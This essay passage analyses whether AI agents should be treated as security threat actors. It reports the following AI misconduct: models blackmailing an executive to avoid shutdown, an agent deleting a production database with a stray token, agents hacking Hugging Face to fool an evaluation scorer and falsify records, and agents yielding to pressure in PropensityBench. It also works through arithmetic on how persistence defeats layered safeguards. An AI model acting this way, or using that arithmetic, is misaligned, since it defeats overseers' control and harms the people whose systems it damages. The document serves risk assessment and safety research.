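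"AI as Normal Technology" argues that defences against human misuse will also protect against misaligned systems. This is reasonable, since a filter that stops a criminal's malicious email will also stop an agent's. But the paper expects little from the model itself because the model lacks context, and an agent on a long task has a great deal of context. It chose the steps, and its scaffolding keeps sending it the record of them. Developers can therefore try to train it not to combine steps in harmful ways, and testers can measure whether the training worked. Some downstream defences also guard only against outsiders. A filter for incoming mail, for example, does nothing about an agent that already works inside the company with an employee's access.

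Narayanan and Kapoor define misaligned AI as AI that acts against the intent of its developer or user. In such cases nobody intends harm. The system works as designed or commanded, but the design or command fails to capture what people wanted. The AWS incident seems to fit this definition. Their scepticism is about catastrophic misalignment, which they call a speculative risk.

In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research might show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. Measurements can't resolve the uncertainty in a forecast of nuclear war in the same way. The comparison is a reason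 to keep measuring AI systems, including how readily models do harm that nobody asked for.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that the paperclip catastrophe is doubtful, mainly because organisations hand over responsibility to AI gradually. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with an important decision.

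That argument works well for faults that appear early and often, but less well for rare ones. An agent that does something harmful in one task out of a thousand has about a 90% chance of completing a hundred-task trial without incident (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). If the company then gives the agent ten thousand tasks, the company should expect about ten incidents. The calculation also assumes that the trial resembles the job, which is hard to ensure because, as Sehwag's team found, a detail as small as a tool's name can change what an agent does.

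A system might also behave well during the trial because it is being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models. They call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, and expect AI to help people detect it. They also warn about reinforcement learning that pursues a single objective over a long period. In one boat-racing game, an agent trained this way learned to circle the same targets for points and never finished the race. They expected such agents to be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. That forecast looks less reliable now that reward training has helped produce agents that complete tasks lasting many hours, although developers train these agents on a wide range of tasks instead of a single objective.

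### Inaccurate, but not absurd

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor use the phrase "category error" about regulation, not about treating AI systems as threat actors. They warn that regulators may be making a category error when they class whole fields such as insurance or hiring as high-risk, because the tasks within each field vary so much. By "threat actors" they mean people, such as those who carry out cyberattacks. They do object to viewing AI as a humanlike intelligence, on the grounds that this is currently neither accurate nor useful for understanding AI's effects on society and is unlikely to become so in the future they foresee. New evidence could count against that claim, but not against a strict charge of category error.

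A footnote narrows the claim further by leaving open whether an individual user is better off thinking of a particular system as a tool or as something like an intern or a co-worker. A security analyst who has to predict how one agent will behave on one network is in much the same position as that user.

"AI as Normal Technology" takes its firmest position on responsibility for harm, arguing that developers and deployers should have the primary responsibility for preventing accidents. Its claim about what AI is concerns AI's place in society, and it doesn't argue that AI systems lack goals. It makes many predictions about economies and institutions but very few about what a given agent will do when something blocks it. An analyst could accept the whole essay and still list an agent as a functional actor.

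Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) wrote *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* after several incidents involving agents from OpenAI and Anthropic, looking for a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. They say that hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked the company Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. This explains the break-in by the agents' goal, as someone taking Dennett's intentional stance would, and doesn't imply that the agents have minds or are to blame.

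### Measuring reliability

In 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor also worked on how to test agents. The Berkman Klein Center (2026), a research centre at Harvard, reported in February that they had co-written a paper recommending that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy. Narayanan (2026) explained the idea in July in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at ICML, a major machine-learning conference.

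None of the agent benchmarks that Narayanan's team examined could distinguish between two kinds of agent with 70% accuracy. One kind completes the same seven tasks out of ten every time, so a company could give it those seven and keep the other three for its staff. The other kind has a 30% chance of failing at any task, so its chance of completing the same task ten times in a row is below 3%.

The team sorted its measures of reliability into four groups. Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result each time, and robustness is how well it handles small changes in its environment. Calibration is whether it can tell from its own record whether it did the task correctly. Operational safety is whether people can recover from its failures, which may be impossible if it deletes a production database. Among models that three leading companies released over about two years, accuracy rose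 sharply, but reliability improved by only five to ten percentage points.

These measures support the critics' case because they describe in detail how software can cause harm without an adversary and without wearing out like a disk. But a highly reliable agent can still be highly prone to cause harm. An agent that takes the same forbidden shortcut every time is perfectly consistent, and it may correctly report that it finished the task. An analyst needs to know what the agent does consistently before treating an improvement in reliability as good news.

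Narayanan expects knowledge workers to become more like crane operators, who control a machine that does the lifting. The comparison suits what he calls collaboration agents, which work alongside a person, better than it suits automation agents, because a crane doesn't choose its next load. He complains that the industry builds both kinds in the same way. He also thinks that for now an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, being automated and working where the stakes are high. Companies that try for all three are the most likely to need to include the agent in their threat models.

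### If AI begins to improve itself

In the same keynote, Narayanan defended the normal-technology framework as correct and useful "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson had called the essay one of the best and wisest pieces of writing about AI, then asked what would follow if it was wrong.

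Narayanan answers that self-improvement, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence are separate developments, none of which implies another. A company that announces self-improvement might have a program that tries thousands of small changes and keeps the ones that work, or it might have a system that can replace the creativity of every AI researcher. He thinks the near-term version will mostly improve things that are easy to check, such as speed and efficiency.

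This condition matters less for a threat model than the debate suggests. The agent at AWS didn't need to improve itself to take down a service. Thompson quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who says that AI still "cannot operate without supervision" and so has not fully taken over a single job. That is evidence about employment, but a system that needs supervision can still do a lot of damage when someone leaves it unsupervised.

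Narayanan was bluntest about a future in which AI systems own and run companies. He said that this would be dystopian even if the systems were aligned, because it would harm human dignity and democratic government, and that people should use policy and politics to prevent it. Many people who fear misaligned AI would agree. But this is a view about what people should allow, and it doesn't help an analyst predict what such a company would do if one existed anyway. Analysts who oppose these companies would still need to make that prediction.

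The distinction he draws may also be hard to maintain. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses an interview in which he seemed to foresee that chief executives could hand most or all of their big decisions to AI oracles. The post argues that such systems would have to be close to general intelligence. They also pose a problem for control, because an executive who always follows the oracle is the rubber stamp that Narayanan and Kapoor warned about.

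In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position and announced STABL, a research organisation to develop it. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take self-improvement seriously enough to test for it. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers by leading agents. They favour a broad range of defences in which alignment is "only one part", and they want resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm, to become central.

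This is close to the view of Narayanan and Kapoor, who in 2025 gave alignment a real but very limited role in control. Propensity tests are also useful on their view, because anyone combining several defences has to know how much protection each one offers. For alignment, that means measuring how a model behaves under pressure when a harmful option is available.

### Markets, bureaucracies and models

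In *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi call it a category error to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They build on *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), which they wrote with the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the social scientist James Evans. That paper called talk of large models as intelligent agents "fundamentally misconceived", but it argued only that people should not view the models "primarily" as agents.

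In the 2026 essay, Farrell and Shalizi group language models with markets and bureaucracies, which also compress information from huge numbers of people into something usable. A price reduces countless facts about supply and demand to one number, and a census sorts a population into a few categories. Farrell and Shalizi call these summaries coarse-grainings. Each one loses detail, and some people gain from the loss. In nineteenth-century Chicago, traders sorted grain into broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect it. The owners of grain elevators then mixed good grain with poor until the blend just qualified for a better grade, at the farmers' expense.

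On this account, a language model is a coarse-graining of an enormous body of text. Its users are really in a relationship with the people who wrote the text, even though the other party seems to be a machine. Shalizi (2025) had earlier described language models as "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval". People have long spoken of markets, nations and bureaucracies as if they were intelligent agents with their own plans. Farrell and Shalizi think that neither these institutions nor today's AI has anything that could reasonably be called intentionality.

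The comparison with bureaucracies is also an argument against the objection. NIST counts organisations and states among possible adversaries, and a foreign intelligence service is a bureaucracy. Analysts study its aims and habits to predict its next operation without first asking whether it has a mind beyond those of its staff. If a bureaucracy can be a threat actor without intentionality, a lack of intentionality does not by itself rule out a model.

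Farrell and Shalizi could reply that an intelligence service consists of people who have intentions and choose its targets. This is a real difference. They would say that people are behind a language model too, because people wrote its training text. But those writers had no part in choosing an agent's next command, and most don't know the agent exists. An analyst who wants to predict the command will learn little from the writers' motives and has to study the agent.

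Farrell and Shalizi also make claims about how models behave, which are more useful for prediction. They deny that language models are optimisers, since the optimising happens during training. Citing Hägele and colleagues, they add that models increasingly become "hot messes" as they continue to reason, and that making them bigger will not readily solve this. If an agent's failures are mostly incoherent, an analyst should expect scattered damage that looks more like a series of accidents than a campaign and is hard to predict from the agent's goals. This is a better objection to the actor framing than the charge of category error, because experiments can test whether a particular agent's failures are mostly incoherent.

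They also give a reason for caution about the experiments. Developers train statistical models to do well on average, even though this makes them do worse in rare situations, and a model may give no sign that it is in one. Tests built from common situations therefore tend to make an agent look more predictable than it is.

### What a deployer can find out

Margaryan's essay for the Oxford Internet Institute and Narayanan and Kapoor's work use different arguments, but both focus the analysis of harm on the people who build and use AI systems. Both face a practical difficulty, because a deployer cannot analyse behaviour that the developer has not measured.

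A small firm that rents an agent to manage its invoices can read the agent's logs and restrict its access. But the logs won't show how the agent behaves when the approved payment system is down and a forbidden one still works, unless that has already happened. The firm could test this, but it may not have the staff to do it well. Narayanan and Kapoor note that defenders have an advantage because they can examine a system's internals, but with most commercial models only the developer can do that.

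*AI as Normal Technology* points out that the developer of a general-purpose model, by contrast, cannot foresee every setting in which customers will use it, so regulators would be asking the impossible if they made the developer responsible for the risks of each one. A threat model needs information from both the firm, which knows what accounts its agent can reach, and the developer, which is in the best position to find out what the agent tends to do when something blocks it.

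Several of Narayanan and Kapoor's policy proposals would help to bring them together, including transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, mandatory reporting of harmful incidents and legal protection for outside researchers. The most useful disclosure for the firm with the invoices would be how often the agent works around a safeguard, and under what conditions. To measure this, a developer has to test what the agent does when no criminal is directing it.

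## Assessments that name the model as the threat actor, 2025 to 2026

Developers and outside researchers began publishing tests of that kind in 2025, and several of the tests named the model itself as the threat actor. Most also stated their assumptions about the model, with varying care.

### The model as a disloyal insider

In June 2025 Anthropic published experiments that treated language models as possible insider threats, the security term for people who do harm with access their employer gave them. The researchers placed sixteen models from several companies in simulated businesses. TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) describes how they gave the models control of an email account. In the best-known scenario, the emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. The researchers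 counted how often the model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

Fortune's *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reported blackmail rates of 96% for Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. The researchers varied two conditions: a conflict between the model's assigned goal and the company's new direction, and a threat to replace the model. Either condition alone could produce blackmail, but it all but disappeared when the researchers removed both.

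*Agentic misalignment* (2025), from the law firm DLA Piper, cites these results as a reason to limit AI agents with the same kinds of structural, procedural and technical controls that companies already use for insider risk.

Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that the setting was contrived. They showed the model the compromising email, left it few milder ways to protect its goal, and gave it a deadline. They also said they knew of no such behaviour in real use. The 96% figure therefore applies to one scenario and is not a forecast of how models will behave in office work.

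Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in about 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in about 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. This is evidence against the simplest form of the suspicion that the models recognised a thriller and supplied the expected next scene. If recognising the fiction had caused the blackmail, it should have been more common in the runs where the model wrote that it was being tested. The comparison is not a clean experiment, because the runs were grouped by what the model happened to write. But it gives testers reason to worry that an artificial scenario may understate how often a model would do the same thing in actual use.

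### Six kinds of pressure

A single scenario can mislead. *PropensityBench*, published in November 2025, used 5,874 tasks. Sehwag and colleagues built 979 scenarios in cybersecurity, biological security, chemical security and self-proliferation (an AI system copying or spreading itself), and combined each with six kinds of pressure. The agent might be short of time, money or computing resources. It might stand to gain more autonomy, face a threat to its own continued operation, or receive cues about whether anyone was evaluating it.

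The pressure came as twelve messages, each more insistent than the last and signed by increasingly senior people. A run ended when the agent used the harmful tool or when the messages ran out. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score, 79.0%, and OpenAI's o3 had the lowest of the four models the team examined most closely. All four were much more likely to choose the harmful tool under high pressure than under none. A model's general capability was only weakly related to its score, and the team found a wide gap between models' statements about safety policies and their subsequent actions.

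The test's threat model assumes a goal-directed agent, but the scores don't depend on that assumption. An agent that kept trying the safe tool, or reported that it was broken, would have scored well, so the test could have shown that the assumption predicts behavior poorly. The test can't show why an agent gave in, because a model that had learned from office fiction that people cut corners when the boss writes a third time could produce the same scores.

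An agent can also score high even if it is unlikely to use the harmful tool after any one message. Suppose the chance is a constant 12% after each message. Over twelve messages, the agent will use the tool in about 78% of runs (1 − 0.88¹² ≈ 0.78), which is nearly Gemini's score. The real chance probably rose as the messages grew harsher, but the example shows how small chances add up when the situation never lets the agent finish any other way.

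### A profile that leaves intent blank

Sehwag's team had to assume a goal to design its tasks. In June 2026 Bollinger and colleagues profiled an AI system outside human control using the Diamond Model, which does not require a goal. Analysts of computer intrusions use this model to describe an attacker through four connected features: adversary, capability, infrastructure and victim. Bollinger and colleagues chose it partly because an analyst can record what machines an intruder used and what it was able to do, and leave the motive blank until there is evidence for it. Intrusion analysts often profile attackers without knowing their goals, whereas the category-error objection starts from the premise that a threat actor has goals.

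The paper describes two profiles. In the first, an agent escapes its developer's control and accumulates computing power, money and other resources. The researchers thought this required abilities that AI systems had not fully shown. In the second, an institution deploys an agent legitimately and the agent optimises beyond what anyone intended. This needs no new ability, and the researchers recommended focusing monitoring on it first. They gave the AWS deletion as an example of how it might begin.

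Bollinger's team warned that the term "threat actor" risks making AI systems sound human. They adopted it for its structured vocabulary and disclaimed any view about the nature of machine agency. The disclaimer is sound, but it covers only what AI systems are. The first profile's entry for intent describes an agent that has come to preserve itself because doing so helps it reach its other goals. That is a prediction about behaviour, and it could be wrong whatever the nature of machine agency. The second profile depends much less on such a prediction.

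Critics would probably agree with some of what they wrote. They observed that a rogue AI has no ideology or associates for an investigator to trace, but that an investigator can trace the company that built it, the choices made in training, and the setting in which someone let it act alone. They also warned that people review an agent's work less carefully as it proves useful, and may let it make decisions they never meant to delegate. An analyst who starts by treating the agent as the actor can therefore end up studying its operators.

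### What a "low" rating rests on

Anthropic now considers the model as an actor in its regular risk assessments. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) treated harmful actions that start with the model separately from misuse by people, and rated the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". One of its writers was Holden Karnofsky, who in 2012 had urged researchers to consider AI that would only advise. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the company's newer document, points out that Anthropic had raised its rating to "low" by that month.

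Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues through a chain of numbered claims. It first claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning that they probably could not do much serious harm in secret. It also claims that the known misalignment would do little harm, that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably contain much of what remained. A separate claim covers misalignment that a person has deliberately planted in a model. In that case, both the human and the model need to be listed as threat actors, because the human supplies the harmful aim and the model later carries it out without direction.

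METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had already examined the risk from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used inside their own companies. In October 2026, three METR staff members published an outside assessment of Anthropic's claims, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had claimed. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a rise in risk.

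The low rating rests on the models' lack of capability, so it will not survive an improvement in capability, and METR's own measurements show capabilities rising fast. A rating based on propensity might survive such an improvement, though somebody would have to check. The reviewers did not find that the models lacked harmful tendencies, so a critic cannot cite the word "low" as a sign that models are mere tools.

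Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though METR says that the company redacted nothing and that no conclusion changed. Examples that appeared only in the internal version made the reviewers think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

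### The ape-language comparison

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), the Oxford cognitive neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield and his co-authors, several of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, doubted whether much of this research could support its conclusions. They compared studies of AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend, with 1970s attempts to teach language to apes.

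A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan, and admirers concluded that she had invented a name for it. She may instead have been signing for the water and the bird separately. Herbert Terrace, a psychologist who had hoped to teach a chimpanzee called Nim to form sentences, later studied video recordings of the lessons and found that many of Nim's signs copied what his teachers had just signed. Research on teaching language to apes lost much of its standing as a result.

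Summerfield and his co-authors saw the same faults in research on scheming. Researchers relied on anecdotes, often had no control condition, had only a vague theory of scheming, and described results with words such as "pretends" or "wants" that went beyond the evidence. The captcha story closely fits this description.

The blackmail experiments addressed part of this complaint, because the researchers ran the scenario repeatedly and removed the supposed causes. *PropensityBench* addresses more of it, because the team compared behaviour with and without pressure and, as a good control, renamed the harmful tool without changing its function. The maze experiments of February 2026 tested more directly whether the agent was pursuing a goal or acting from habit, by removing a locked door to see whether it would still collect the key. *PropensityBench* has no comparable condition, because its safe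 tool never works. The paper's language is also open to Summerfield's criticism, because "latent inclinations" suggests something hidden inside the model, while the data are rates of tool use.

Incidents are harder to count in the world than in a laboratory. Bollinger and colleagues cite a British project, the Loss of Control Observatory, that searched more than 183,000 publicly shared transcripts of conversations with AI systems and identified 698 credible incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026, about 0.4% of the collection. People share conversations because something odd happened in them, so the percentage doesn't show how common such incidents are in ordinary use. Monthly incidents grew 4.9-fold over the period, which could reflect a change in the models, in how many people used agents, or in what users thought worth posting.

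A developer can better assess how often its models cause incidents because it also has the transcripts of uneventful runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security evaluations. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. After finding the fourth case, the company searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

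The four incidents are far more than an anecdote, but dividing them by 481 million transcripts would be misleading because the model probably had no opportunity to break into anything in most of them. The useful denominator is the number of runs in which a model had both internet access and a reason to attack a computer. All four incidents also came from evaluations that a single outside partner had built. Another concern is that a Claude model did the reviewing, and it might overlook conduct that Claude models tend to excuse.

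Summerfield's critique is strongest against claims about what a model wants. It is weaker against measurements of how often a model takes a forbidden action under stated conditions, because these can be reported without describing the model in mental terms. The comparison with apes also fails in one respect, since Terrace's question was whether Nim understood his signs, whereas a company whose agent sends a threatening email has a problem whether or not the agent understood it.

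### Hazard analysis without an actor

Critics of the actor framing can offer an alternative. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed a method of hazard analysis that does not require an adversary. She starts from the observation that complex systems often fail even though every part works. In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander, most probably because its software treated the jolt of the legs unfolding as contact with the ground and shut off the engines about forty metres up. The sensors had detected a real jolt, and the software did what its specification required.

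Her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis or STPA, has four steps. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, a diagram of which people and programs give commands to which others and what feedback they receive. For each command, they ask when it would be dangerous:

- the controller does not give it when it is needed;
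- the controller gives it in circumstances where it does harm;
- the command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- the command stops too soon or goes on too long.

Finally, they work out what could lead the controller to do this. A controller may be a person, a department or a piece of software. It acts on its information about the state of whatever it controls, which Leveson calls a process model. Many accidents begin when that information is wrong, as it was on the lander.

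In 2014 Leveson and William Young extended the approach to computer security. They argued that defenders should begin with the losses they cannot accept, since they control their own system but not who attacks it. STPA suits AI agents better than NIST's four types of threat source because it can be applied to an agent that is neither hostile nor worn out. Analysts only need to know which commands the agent can give and when those commands would do harm.

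### One deletion, three threat models

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for running car-rental businesses. The founder, Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, where programmers test changes, when it encountered a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

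To do so it needed an access token, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains. According to Crane, nobody there knew that Railway's tokens gave authority over everything, including production. Railway's system required no confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds. It also erased the backups, because Railway stored them in the same volume. On Saturday morning customers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings, and the latest backup that PocketOS could recover was three months old. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the organisation's incident monitor, puts the outage at 30 hours.

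Crane asked the agent why it had done this. It listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane called this a confession, but it is better to treat it as a plausible reconstruction, because a language model given the record of a disaster and asked to explain it will produce an explanation that fits. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that he put more weight on the surrounding systems than on the model.

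An analyst who treats the case as misuse looks for a person who wanted the data deleted and finds nobody. Tests for misuse would check whether the model refuses a stranger's request to destroy a company's records, and what a thief could do with a stolen token. The token test would have been worth running because it would have shown how much authority the token had. PocketOS would have learned nothing from the refusal test, since nobody had made such a request.

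Treating the agent as a faulty component leads to different checks. Engineers would run it on a few hundred ordinary jobs and count the destructive commands, see whether Railway's system asks for confirmation, and try to restore the database from a backup. The restoration drill alone might have saved the company's data. But the engineers could easily have recorded a low fault rate in the trial runs, because an agent with working credentials has no reason to look for a token. The runs would not have tested what the agent does when its credentials fail. The engineers might also have judged the token safe where it was, since no program opened that file in normal operation.

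Only the actor version focuses on how the agent responds to an obstacle. Assessors would assign the same job, deliberately break the credentials, leave a powerful token in an unrelated file, and count how often the agent uses the token. They could then explicitly forbid using it and count again. This test is the most likely to have revealed the route the agent took.

Yet the actor version would probably have failed to predict the deletion of the production database. The deletion did nothing to repair staging, and an agent that competently pursued its task would have avoided it. An analyst who relied on the competent, goal-directed agent of *PropensityBench* could have predicted the search for a token, but not the loss of the data. Dennett had warned that the intentional stance misses blunders of this kind. The actor version also directs analysts' attention to the agent's conduct, so they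 may never ask where the backups are.

STPA works well for analyzing the blunder. An analyst would start with the loss of production data, ask what could issue a command to delete it, and find every token with that authority. A mistaken guess about which environment the command affects is a wrong process model, the same type of fault as the lander's. Drawing the control structure correctly is harder. PocketOS believed that its token managed web domains, so a diagram drawn in good faith would have shown no line from that token to the database. The method would have worked only if somebody had checked the token's actual permissions rather than its intended purpose.

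### What persistence does to an estimate

The PocketOS agent met one obstacle and, so far as Crane's account shows, found a way past it quickly. On longer tasks an agent may meet the same obstacle many times, and the arithmetic then changes. Suppose a company's safeguards have a gap that an agent finds with probability 1% on any one try. An engineer who expects a single random fault will put the risk at 1%. If an agent makes *n* independent tries, the probability that it finds the gap is

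P = 1 − (1 − 0.01)ⁿ

For 300 tries, that is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The probability passes one half at the 69th try.

Both estimates assume the same safeguards and differ only in how many times the agent tries. If it stops after three refusals and asks a person for help, the probability is about 3%, but it rises to near certainty if the agent keeps trying. Inspecting the company's safeguards would not show how many times the agent will try, because that depends on the agent's behaviour.

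A second barrier helps less than it should. Suppose each of two barriers gives way with probability 1% on a try. If a random fault has to defeat both at the same moment, the chance is one in ten thousand each time, and even 300 occasions bring it only to about 3%. An agent that gets past the first barrier can keep what it has gained and spend its remaining tries on the second. It then needs any two successes in 300 tries, and the probability of that is

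1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ − (300 × 0.01 × 0.99²⁹⁹) ≈ 0.80

Engineers who add a second barrier and expect a risk of 3% would in fact face one of 80%.

These figures assume that the attempts are independent. If they aren't, the true chance of success can be lower or higher. An agent that repeats the same failed command 300 times has in effect tried once. Copies of one model are likely to try the same things, so hundreds of agents working together, as in the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, may not make hundreds of independent attempts. But an agent that keeps notes can do better than chance. If the gap is in one of a hundred places, a random search finds it within a hundred tries 63% of the time, while an agent that never looks in the same place twice is certain to find it.

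The gap may also not exist. If half of all companies have no gap, and an agent has a 2% chance per try of finding the gap in each of the others, the average chance of success on the first try is again 1%. The chance of having succeeded rises to about 50% after 300 tries and hardly increases after that. Analysts therefore need to know whether their 1% measures the difficulty of finding a real gap, which an agent can overcome by trying repeatedly, or their own doubt about whether a gap exists, in which case more tries may not help.

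A hazard model can represent all of this. Safety engineers routinely multiply how often a safeguard fails on demand by how often it is needed, and they could enter 300 demands. They usually take that number from past demand, which works for storms and power cuts because the safeguard doesn't affect how often they happen. But a persistent agent makes its next attempt partly because the last one was refused.

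STPA can accommodate this too. An analyst can list "requests access again by another route after a refusal" as a dangerous command and explain it by a control rule that continues until the task is complete. But that analyst has then described a functional actor without calling it one, and the two camps will run the same tests and calculate the same risk. They differ only in where they tend to look first. Someone thinking about an actor asks what would help the agent finish its task, and so may think of a token in a forgotten file, while someone using STPA starts from the database and is more likely to notice that its backups would be lost with it.

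The calculation also shows which safeguards help most. Crane wanted deletions to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete, tokens limited to particular operations, and backups stored elsewhere. If the first two cut the chance of an unauthorised deletion from 1% to one in a million on each try, the chance over 300 tries would be only 0.03%. Written instructions in the agent's prompt, which PocketOS already had, protect far less, because an agent that ignores them once in a hundred times is likely to do so at some point if it gets enough tries.

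## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 as a test case

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents difficult tasks, a rule about how to do them and, in some cases, several days to keep trying. About 700 of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Both sides of the dispute over whether to treat AI systems as threat actors cite the attack as evidence, and readers can check their claims against two reports published on 26 August 2026.

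One is OpenAI's technical report on its own investigation. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes what the agents did and the reasoning they wrote down as they worked. It is by two members of METR's staff and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

### The test and the attack

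The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use it to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests. It relied on isolating the agents from the internet and from one another.

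The instructions told each agent to use only the intended flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. OpenAI omitted the exact prompt from its report (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*), so outsiders depend on the investigators' description. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to persist and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

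Many of the tasks had no intended solution. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible used shared software to leave a message asking other agents for help. Within hours, more than 50 agents had joined this message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Safeguards at both OpenAI and Hugging Face failed, and on 11 July the agents got into Hugging Face's production systems, where they copied private data and code. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July and announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its agents were involved.

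### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how their work would be scored, rather than to steal the answers. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they had read the research paper describing ExploitGym, and they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. From the evening of 9 July until the attack, they worked mostly on ways to fool this scorer, including falsifying the record.

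The investigators had an AI system analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in task solutions or records of other attempts, and 44 as exploring opportunistically. Many had several motives, but the main one was understanding the scorer for about 60% of the agents and finding solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail. OpenAI gives a simpler explanation, that the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions online.

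OpenAI's scorer did not read the agents' records. According to the investigators, the agents could have earned perfect scores by submitting the flags they had already generated. Someone who knew how OpenAI scored the test would have expected them to submit those flags and stop. To explain why they kept going for days, an analyst has to include their mistaken assumption that the scorer read their records. This fits Dennett's warning that anyone who takes the intentional stance must guess what information a system has.

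The agents also wrote that they were breaking the rules. One noted that its user had authorised only the target server. Another wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of its task, though they checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for this.

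A few agents held back. One refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another vetoed a proposal to email the owner of a private dataset, objecting that this would be social engineering, or manipulating a person to gain access. The agent that proposed it dropped the idea. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that had considered alerting a human, but none that tried.

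### What the investigators could establish

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which they estimated covered slightly over 90% of the activity on the message board from 7 to 13 July. Many transcripts were too long to read in full, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making mistakes and adopting the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent had been deceptive, and the investigators could not rule out that it had lied to them.

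OpenAI chose the dates for the investigation, limited verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning to thirty and could remove any non-public information. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They could not run the internal model, and they did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the tallies of motives, and the evidence about training comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

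### A tool left running

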